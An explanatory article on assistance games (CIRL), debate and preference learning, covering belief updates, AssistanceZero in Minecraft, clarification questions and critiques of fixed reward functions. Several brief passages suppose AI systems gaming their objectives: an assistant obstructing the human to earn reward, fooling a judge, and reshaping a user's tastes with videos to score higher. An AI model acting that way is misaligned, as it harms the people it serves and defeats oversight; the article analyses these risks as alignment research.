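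### What the robot has to remember

When two players each have private information, finding their best pair of strategies is hard. Each player's observations affect what she does, so the other player has to reason about everything she may have seen. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

CIRL games are easier to solve because θ is the only private information. A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you want coffee, fill the kettle, and if you want toast, slice the bread". The human applies the rule to her θ and acts.

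The coordinator is now the only decision-maker, and it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent has to act without seeing the full state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game has an equivalent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For example, a kitchen with 1,000 possible states and 20 possible values of θ gives 20,000 hidden states. In the general problem, the hidden states would also have to include each player's observation history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

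It follows that the robot needs to keep track of only two things, the current state and its belief about θ, which is a probability for each possible value. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\theta) \times P(\text{the human's action} \mid \text{state}, \theta)$$

Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and she reaches for a mug. If she does this 90% of the time when she wants coffee and 30% of the time when she wants tea, the probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. After this update, the robot no longer needs to remember that she reached for the mug, because its best action depends only on the current state and its current belief about what she wants.

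The last factor in the formula is the human model, the robot's assumption about how her actions depend on what she wants. With a different human model, the robot would draw a different conclusion from the same mug.

The smaller problem is still hard because, at each step, the coordinator has to choose a rule that specifies the human's action for every possible θ. If the human has 5 actions and θ has 20 possible values, there are 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) such rules.

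### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why a human would teach. The human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

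The robot gets no further information before it acts, so it does best by treating its average estimate of θ as the true value. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should therefore make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples, and the robot expects her to make whatever is worth most to her immediately, as in IRL. Such a person would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half.

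| The human makes | Value of her items | What the robot infers | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The robot wrongly infers that θ is 0.5, but this leads to a better result than what it would have inferred if she had chosen the option worth most on her own turn.

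How strongly must she prefer staples before it's better to make two of them? Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The two are equal when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips when θ rises above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values she should make one of each.

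A robot that learns of this new rule has no reason to change its behaviour. Two staples now mean θ is between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so the robot still makes 90 staples. One of each means θ is near the middle, so the robot still makes 50 of each. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the human's choice in 11% of cases. The example proves that demonstrating one's own best behaviour is not always the best way to teach, but it doesn't show how much teaching helps in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach the robot, since a system that assumes otherwise may misinterpret them.

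They measured the benefit in a simulation of a robot on a grid, where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random position and had to collect as much reward as it could by itself. In the condition based on IRL's assumption, the human went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there. The robot learned where that area was but little else. In the teaching condition, the human chose the path τ that maximised

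$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

φ(τ) is the amount of each reward-relevant feature along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. The second term is a penalty for differing from φ_θ, the average features the robot would expect from someone with her θ. η sets how much she cares about being understood. In the published example, she visited both valuable areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward came much closer to the true reward.

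Across 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, teaching improved results on every measure, including the reward the robot missed by not knowing θ. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be good but imperfect. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the human's path, and if it expected perfection, many values of θ would lead to the same path. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would choose such paths.

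### A robot that expects to be taught

In the paperclip example, the human adapts to a robot that doesn't expect her to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines what happens when the robot takes her adaptation into account.

One example is a game in which a human and a robot build a wide or tall shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player adds one more. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot sees where the human puts her block before it places its own. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

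Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 25%. She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone reasons that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. It updates its belief to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 40\%$$

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, she gets the tall shape whatever she does, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

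Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot reason one level further. A person who wants the tall shape could put her block on top or at the side, but only a block on top makes her goal clear to a naive robot. If that robot sometimes makes mistakes, she does better to choose the top. When its choices are moderately random, a block on top earns her an average of 1.76 points and a block at the side earns 1.20. A perfectly rational person who wants the tall shape will therefore always choose the top, so one who chooses the side must want the wide shape. A robot that knows this completes the right shape every time.

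The human loses nothing by signalling this way, because the top is a correct place for a block in the tall shape and the side is a correct place in the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies whenever each goal has actions that identify it and the human loses nothing by taking them. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions, and its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player. The paperclip game doesn't meet the conditions, because three actions can't identify every value of θ between 0 and 1.

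The robot's extra reasoning can make it do worse if the human doesn't reason the same way. Suppose a quarter of users want the wide shape, and those who want the tall one place their block without thinking, half of them at the side. The naive robot always builds the tall shape and satisfies 75% of users. The robot that expects to be taught satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape but only half of the others, 62.5% in all. Earlier researchers had raised this kind of objection. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least lets the human get either shape, so she can correct it, whereas the naive robot builds the tall one whatever she does. They tested the method only in calculations on this example.

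### Building a house from an unknown plan

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games, the later name for CIRL games, only with fewer than 20 possible goals. A typical task was collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can't see the plan or talk to her, but it can watch her and place or break blocks.

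The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. The reward parameters θ are the plan, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players earn 1 point when either places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 point when either makes a mistake. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

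Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a model of the human, then look for the assistant's best response to it. This turns the game into a problem for a single agent, as in Fern and colleagues' model. The simulated human doesn't work out how best to teach the assistant, although she may imitate people who do. The developers draw each plan from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, so they know θ during training and can compute the true reward. No such collection exists for most of what people want from an assistant.

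The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it built almost nothing. The shared reward depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point, so early in training PPO mainly learned that touching blocks is usually a mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped a little, but they warn that it changes the assistant's goal in the game and could be dangerous. An assistant rewarded only for its own work has a reason to stop the human from working.

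Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, is based on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a search has to know how each move changes the position and how good the result is. In an assistance game, both depend on a plan that the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict what is missing. Its network has four outputs:

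- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each type of block at each position in the plan
- a probability for each action the human might take next

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human response from its predictions, and estimates the reward as an average over the plans it considers possible:

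$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here h is the history so far, and h′ also includes the two new actions. If the network assigns a 70% probability to a brick belonging in a certain position, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so it is better for the assistant to wait until the human's next actions make the plan clearer. After each batch of games, training moves the network's action probabilities towards the search's choices and corrects its predictions using the plan and the human's actual moves.

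Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 games, using houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

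AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose actions from the trained network without search, so search matters mainly during training. A version whose network could not carry information from one step to the next did not help at all, as the theory predicts for a robot that can't keep a belief about θ.

The results also depended on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were reinforcement learning systems that had learned to build houses as well as they could. They were unrealistically fast, finishing about 80% of a house within three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Three others imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. These predicted people's actions well, but their small errors built up and they worked too slowly. The last three combined imitation with search and came closest to real people's speed. In general, they also produced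 the best assistants, while the two that assumed near-optimal behaviour produced the worst.

To compare AssistanceZero with common ways of training AI systems, Laidlaw and colleagues built two more assistants. The first learned to predict what the human would do next, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next lines of a program. The second started from that model and learned to imitate a human expert who had helped people build, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF. In simulation, the first assistant built 2.3% of the house, the second built 2.9%, and AssistanceZero built 26%.

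They then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, participants worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they gave the imitation-trained assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, the player broke a single extra block, and the assistant removed the rest.

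The study shows that an assistance game with an enormous number of possible goals can produce an assistant that real people find useful. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than RLHF. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, and the study did not include a full RLHF condition because people would struggle to judge single actions, more than half of which are steps in some direction.

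Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the method to language models but did not test this. Messages would replace actions, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the simulated user would earn no reward, because the judge would know the task. The assistant could still gain by fooling the judge, which is the problem that debate tries to solve.

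### Learning to work together over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible assistance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. The human's preference θ can change between rounds. In each round, she sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward, unlike the robot in the original definition.

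The two players have no agreed code at the start, so they have to learn what each action means while using the same actions to earn reward. There are also many possible strategies. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs of strategies, or about 30 billion.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. The shortfall is the assistance regret:

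$$\text{regret} = \alpha \times (\text{total reward of the best fixed pair}) - (\text{total reward actually earned})$$

They give efficient algorithms for which α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and the regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to strategies for the assistant, the regret grows only in proportion to √T, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds. If the best pair would earn an average of 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed to approach an average of at least 0.57.

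No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt. So even two players with the same goal may be unable to find the best way to work together in a reasonable time. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

The human also has to follow an algorithm, which keeps the same strategy for long stretches so that the assistant has time to adapt before she changes it. Real people are unlikely to behave like this. The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning good assistance if preferences can change in response to earlier rounds.

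### When a question is worth asking

Unlike the Minecraft assistant, a language model can ask the person what she wants, but many models don't ask enough. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested 14 models with simulated users who began with a vague request. One user who wanted a particular toy excavator said only that she needed something to keep a child busy. The model could ask questions for up to 15 turns and could start work at any point. When it did, the researchers checked which of 15 similar tasks it considered most likely.

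On average, the models picked the right task 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding, where random guessing would give about 7%. People in the same role reached 48%. GPT-5.4 typically started work within two turns, whatever the subject. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what the models could do. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Dai and colleagues also modelled the user as part of the environment, so their test covers the assistant's side of an assistance game but not the user's choice of how to explain what she wants.

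Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant should not ask about everything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between asking and acting as a move in an assistance game. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a question under each interpretation and how much that answer would improve the assistant's response. The assistant asks only if this improvement outweighs the trouble to the user.

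Suppose a user asks an assistant who won the last football World Cup without saying whether she means the men's or the women's tournament. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each clarification subtracts 0.1. If the assistant is 60% sure that she means the men's, answering at once scores 0.6 on average and asking first scores 0.9, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, it should answer at once. If she can correct a mistake, also for a deduction of 0.1, an assistant that is 60% sure should answer at once too, because doing so scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 on average.

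Other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user means. If the same country had won both tournaments, asking which tournament she meant would reduce that uncertainty just as much, but REVOIR would give the question no value because the answer to her original question would be the same either way.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users who appeared in the examples and 56% of those of new users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR answered more accurately than the alternatives when users could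 correct it. It also relied more on their corrections and asked fewer questions than when its first answer was final.

They also found that an ordinary model did not get better at deciding when to ask when it was allowed to reason for longer. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions and appeared to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users. On the factual questions, the simulated users and human annotators agreed in 72 of 89 cases on whether to accept an answer.

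*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a study with real people, in which an assistant trained to clarify requests produced results closer to a reference than the same model without the training. The trained assistant also used less computation, averaging 2,698 tokens (words or pieces of words) per round, compared with 5,563 for the untrained model. Its internal reasoning was shorter, though the text that participants saw was slightly longer. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and the answers contained less hedging and guesswork.

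## Judging what is true and learning what people want

Most of the differences between debate and CIRL follow from who holds the hidden information.

| | Debate | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hidden information | The debaters, who know facts and arguments that the judge doesn't | The human, who knows her reward parameters θ |
| What the human supplies | A verdict on who won | Actions, which may include answers to questions |
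| What comes out | A system trained to give answers that survive an opponent's objections | A robot that acts on its current belief about θ |
| What designers must assume about the human | She can tell who is right once the dispute is small enough, and she follows her instructions | She has a fixed reward function, and her actions depend on it as the human model describes |

Debate is meant to help a person judge what is true, but it assumes that she already knows what counts as a good answer. CIRL, which is meant to help an AI learn what people want, assumes that both players see the state of the world, so it doesn't account for a person who has her facts wrong.

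Developers can score a debate when they know the correct answer, as Irving and colleagues did in their digit experiment. To score an assistant the same way, developers have to know the person's θ, which they rarely do outside tasks like the house-building one used by Laidlaw and colleagues.

### A holiday in Bali or Alaska

The holiday question from the original debate proposal, with invented numbers added, can illustrate both methods. A traveller living in the United States is choosing between Alaska and Bali, and she needs a passport only for Bali.

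| | Bali, passport in time | Bali, passport late | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes warmth | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| She likes cold | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the traveller, who is also the judge, likes warmth and wrongly expects her passport to arrive in time. Without a debate, she books Bali and gets 0. In a debate, Bob recommends Bali and Alice recommends Alaska, because the passport office is taking eight weeks and the Bali flight leaves in five. Bob can't refute this, since the office has no faster service this summer. The traveller chooses Alaska and gets 4. She has learned a fact about her passport but nothing about her own tastes. If she had liked cold, she would have chosen Alaska without the debate and gained nothing from it.

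Now suppose that the passport will arrive in time and that a CIRL robot knows this. It doesn't know what she likes, but gives a 70% probability to a taste for warmth. Leaving aside the trouble of answering a question, its options are worth:

| The robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Book Bali at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Book Alaska at once | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 |
| Ask what she likes, then book | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 |

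Asking gains 1.8 over booking Bali, so the robot should ask if the question inconveniences her by less than that. The whole gain comes from the 30% chance that she likes cold, in which case she gets a trip worth 8 instead of one worth 2. Asking helps most when the robot thinks both tastes are equally likely. Both destinations are then worth 6 on average, and asking first is worth 9. More facts about passports or weather would not help the robot here.

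### When each method meets the other's problem

Suppose again that the passport will arrive in time and that the robot knows it. The traveller likes warmth, but she has read about passport delays and is sure hers will be late. She starts looking at flights to Alaska, which makes sense given what she believes, because 4 is better than 0.

The robot's human model assumes that travellers know the facts and pick the better destination 95% of the time. It started with a 70% probability that she likes warmth, and now updates to

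$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 11\%$$

The robot books Alaska, so she gets 4 when she could have had 10. It has mistaken her false belief for a preference, and watching her for longer makes it more confident in that mistake. If she goes on to look at Alaskan hotels and the robot counts this as separate evidence, the probability falls to about 0.6%.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, set out the standard formula for how belief and taste combine in a choice. The value of an option x is

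$$\nu(x) = \sum_{w} p(w)\, u(x(w))$$

where w runs over the ways the world might be, p(w) is how likely the person thinks each one is, and u is how much she likes the outcome. A traveller who likes warmth and gives her passport a 30% chance of arriving in time values Bali at 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she prefers Alaska. She would do so at any probability below 40%. A traveller who likes cold prefers Alaska whatever she believes. The choice of Alaska alone doesn't reveal which of them the robot is dealing with.

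The same confusion can arise in ordinary work. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, an employee of an online shop decides whether to refund a customer who reports a faulty product. If she refuses, she may believe the customer is lying, or she may care more about the shop's money than about its returns policy. A robot trained on her refusals could learn to distrust customers or to put the shop's money ahead of the policy.

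A robot can guard against this by treating her beliefs as a second unknown. If it allows a 40% chance that she thinks the passport will be late, her interest in Alaskan flights leaves the probability that she likes warmth at about 50%, which is when asking her is most useful. It could also tell her that the passport will arrive on time and see whether she changes her mind. But the designer has to foresee that she might be wrong about passports, which is hard because people can be wrong about almost anything.

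*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version of this repair, in which the system aims for what a person would want if she knew more. This requires the system to be right about the facts, and debate was meant to solve the problem that arises when she can't check whether it is.

Debate has trouble in the opposite case, where everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a company trains a travel adviser by debate and hires people to judge. Bob describes Bali's beaches and Alice describes Alaska's glaciers. Everything they say is true, and the passport will arrive in time. The judge likes cold places, so Alice wins. A customer who likes warmth then follows the advice and takes a trip worth 4 to her when she could have had one worth 10. Bob had no lie to expose, and he might have lost even if he had debated more skilfully.

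The company could include the customer's taste in the question and ask where a person who likes warmth should go. That is close to a question of fact, so the judge's own taste matters much less. But the CIRL robot would still have to learn what the customer likes.

Adding judges doesn't help to find out what a particular customer wants either. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one way to counter people's tendency to favor what they already believe. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right about a fact, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if 60% of possible judges like cold. A panel of 25 recommends Alaska about 85% of the time, which is worse for a customer who likes warmth than a single judge, who recommends it 60% of the time.

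Many questions of value also require weighing several things at once. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater state an overall assessment and the other challenge any part of it, until the debate is about a single consideration. They expect this to work when the considerations add up, and are unsure about other cases. The value of a holiday, for example, may not be a sum of its parts, because a quiet beach can be worth a lot to someone travelling with a friend and very little to the same person alone.

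Irving and colleagues found it easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They were unsure whether arguments could move people away from a mistaken moral feeling. They proposed choosing a topic on which people judging alone are prone to bias and measuring whether the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three. Researchers would need to know which answers are biased, but they may disagree about that on moral questions.

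### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

A person's behaviour can fail to match what she wants because she has a false belief, forgets something, acts on impulse or gives in to habit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a robot can't work out both a person's preferences and her errors from her behaviour alone.

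They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. Her behaviour π, meaning what she would do in every situation, is then

$$\pi = p(R)$$

To make the robot's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows π perfectly. It only has to split π into the right p and R. Take a traveller who always books Bali:

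| What she values | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | She picks the best option | A trip to Bali |
| Cold | She picks the worst option | A trip to Alaska |
| Nothing | She books Bali whatever she values | Nothing in particular |
| Doing exactly what she does | She picks the best option | Leaving her choices as they are |

All four rows predict the same bookings. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could be a rule that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Ordinary IRL also has trouble telling reward functions apart, but a robot can often narrow them down by watching an optimal person in many environments. That wouldn't help here, because the robot already knows what she would do in all of them.

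The loss can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by other researchers showing that, whatever a robot does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. Suppose one of two trips is worth 1 and the other −1, and the robot has no idea which is which. If it always books the same one, it may get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average in either case, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

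Surprisingly, when several explanations fit a person's behavior equally well, choosing the simplest, as scientists often do, doesn't help us work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One can reverse the planner and reward function in any explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and chooses what is worst for her. Reversing both adds only a few characters to the program, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

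They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. "She values doing exactly what she does" is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour, while the sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture that arguments like this support but do not prove. Both claims also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest.

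Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can provide them. They call these normative assumptions and relate their conclusion to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

They see "no reason for despair". People work out each other's preferences every day and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. The usual assumption in IRL, that people choose well apart from random errors, is too strong, and a preference for simplicity is too weak. An assumption between the two might be enough, with the rest learned from data.

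Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the robot assume people make good use of their limited time and mental effort. A person who books the same hotel every year may then be saving herself the work of comparing hotels, so the robot shouldn't conclude that no other hotel would suit her better. It would also give more weight to choices she made after long thought. They say only that this may avoid the problem.

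It still needs a normative assumption. Finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best, so limited effort alone can't rule out the traveller who likes cold and always picks the worst trip. The further assumption that people direct their effort towards what they value does rule her out. Most people would accept this assumption, which makes it a good candidate for the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann were looking for.

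Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered explaining biases as a good use of limited computation, but thought this extremely difficult in practice. They also objected to explaining biases as adaptations to our ancestors' environment, because human goals differ from what evolution selected for. This objection has less force against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who start from the person's own limits and goals.

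In a CIRL game, the normative assumption is the human model, which designers have to supply. They can test it on tasks where they know the person's goal, such as building a given house, but people may make different mistakes in other tasks.

Talking to the person doesn't remove the difficulty, because what she says is also behaviour. The traveller who always picks the worst trip could also always say the opposite of what she means. Such an extreme case isn't a practical concern, but less extreme ones are hard. Suppose a robot sees someone open the same app a hundred times a day. She may love the app, or she may wish she could stop. Her reward function and the help she needs are different in each case.

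### People may have no fixed reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a robot can find a person's reward function, but people may not have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reward function at best approximates what people care about.

One reason is that people can't always rank their options. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, adding $100 to one option should settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which indicate that people have such gaps in their preferences.

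Another reason is that the usual reward function adds up separate rewards for each step, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Keeping a promise doesn't fit this well, because the value of an action then depends on what the person said last week. The function can account for the promise only if the designer includes it in the state description.

People's preferences also change. Some changes come from learning, as when someone tries a food and finds that she likes it. A robot can handle these by assuming that she had a fixed preference and didn't know it yet. Other changes are harder to treat this way. A person may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or come to accept bad conditions because she sees no way out. It isn't clear in either case which preferences the robot should serve.

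*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts reward functions for some tasks. Travel planning is one of its examples, because people usually know how to trade off time against comfort. So the traveller's 10 and 4 are reasonable enough, but similar numbers for freedom and security might not be.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more broadly against training an AI system towards any fixed description of human values. Spizzirri's reasons are that data about behaviour can't establish what is right, some values can't be measured on a common scale, and using the system changes what the words in the description mean. For example, suppose a developer trains an assistant to get users' consent before acting. If users grow attached to the assistant, they may agree to things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant then satisfies the rule as written, but not with the kind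 of consent the developer had in mind.

Spizzirri applies this to assistance games. A robot in such a game is uncertain about which reward function the human has, but it has to assume that she has one. If she has none, more observations might still make the robot confident that it has found it.

Defenders of assistance games can meet part of this objection. Benavoli and colleagues rework the game for people who can't rank all their options. They prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Suppose she picks a country with more freedom half the time and one with more security the other half. A robot that expects good choices with random errors can explain this in two ways. Either she values the two equally, in which case a cheaper flight could decide where she lives, or her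 choices are random and it can learn nothing from them. In the reworked game, the robot doesn't assume that she can always say which option is better, so it doesn't have to treat her hesitation as error.

Spizzirri's reply to methods of this kind is that a robot must pick one option when it acts, so it either weighs the values against each other or chooses arbitrarily. It could instead leave the decision to the person, which Spizzirri considers unworkable if done for every decision. But this may be workable for the hard ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help a person understand such a choice and then let her make it. How burdensome this is depends on how often hard choices come up, which neither side has measured.

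Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values keep developing as it interacts with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that this system, too, would have to weigh conflicting values whenever it acts, though it could revise the weights later. Nobody has shown that such a system can be built, and Spizzirri accepts that its values might drift away from human ones. The argument against fixed descriptions applies only to autonomous systems. Spizzirri considers a fixed description often adequate for a tool that has a narrow task and works under human supervision.

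Defenders have less to say about changes in what people value. In the Minecraft game, each player had one fixed plan. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change between rounds, but their guarantees don't cover changes the assistant causes.

Real assistants can alter what people like. Suppose a robot could turn a traveller who likes cold into one who likes warmth by showing her beach videos for a month. Her best trip would then be worth 10 instead of 8, so a robot that scores itself by her later tastes has a reason to show her the videos. Scoring itself by her original tastes would remove that reason, but the robot would then send her to Alaska even if she had come to love beaches on her own. This dilemma can't arise in the original CIRL game because θ never changes. To deal with it, designers would have to say which changes in a person's values are legitimate, which Zhi-Xuan and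 colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

### The values in a judge's instructions

Debate seems at first to avoid the objection, since its rules don't mention a reward function. The judge only compares the arguments in front of her, so she doesn't need a number for every possible outcome and can accept that two options have no ranking. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. According to Irving and colleagues, Bob would then have to point to an advantage of Bali and show that Alaska has no advantage that the judge considers incomparable with it.

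When a judge is instructed to reward "the most useful true thing", whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what she wants, but whether it is useful does. The instruction doesn't specify whom the statement should be useful to, or how much usefulness could make up for a risk, so the judge decides these using her own values. Irving and colleagues note that when debaters play well but not perfectly, their behaviour depends critically on the judge and her instructions, including how much she values a better argument compared with the exposure of a flaw.

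The company could write more detailed instructions, such as that safety comes before price. Spizzirri's objection to rules for resolving conflicts between values applies here, because such rules are themselves values that people also disagree about. More detail gives the judge less freedom but doesn't settle whose values the instructions should express.

Training can also reintroduce a fixed reward function. Human judges may not have time to decide every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training a reward model on the judges' verdicts, as in RLHF. The model's scores reflect how a particular group judged at a particular time. If the developers stop updating it, the debaters train towards a fixed description of that group's values, which Spizzirri warns against.

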